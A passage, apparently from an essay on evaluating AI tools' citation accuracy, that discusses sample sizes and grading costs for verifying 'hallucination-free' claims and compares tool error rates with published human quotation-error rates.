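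Sellers could object that tests on this scale cost too much. If an expert takes half an hour to grade an answer, grading 3,000 answers takes 1,500 hours, less than a year of full-time work, but grading 300,000 takes 150,000 hours, or about 75 years. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case but accepts that measuring it is unlikely to be practical in every case.

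The objection is a good reason not to demand proof of a 1-in-100,000 error rate from every product, but a seller who claims that rate still needs the evidence for it. A company that can grade only 300 answers can report that it found no errors and that the rate could be as high as 1%. The work required also differs greatly between properties, because software can quickly look up 300,000 citations in an index, while checking whether the cited sources support the answers takes an expert's time.

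A second objection is that people make mistakes too, so a fair test would compare the tool with them. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies of references in medical papers and estimated that 25.4% were wrong in some way and 11.9% seriously wrong. A quotation error in this research usually means a reference that doesn't support the author's claim (Baethge and Jergas, 2025, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*), so the figures concern support more than exact wording. The estimate also depends on the method, and *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) got a lower one by dividing the errors by the number of quotations examined instead of the number of references.

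This comparison is often the right one for someone deciding whether to use a tool. A tool that left 5% of its statements unsupported would be a poor candidate for "hallucination-free" but could still improve on the medical literature. The comparison can also need only a small sample when the difference is large. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 5% and 25%, it takes roughly 40 independent statements from each side. By Kaur's calculation, telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 3,700.

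But people's error rates differ by property. Liu and colleagues found a court discussing a made-up citation as early as 2009, but they describe such fabrications as rare before lawyers began using language models. A tool could therefore support its statements better than people do and still invent far more cases. A seller who relies on the human standard has to compare the tool on each property separately with people who have the same time and sources.

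A tool and a lawyer with equal error rates can also pose different risks. A lawyer's misreading of the deposit statute usually affects one client, but a tool that gets the statute wrong may give the same wrong answer to every lawyer who asks.
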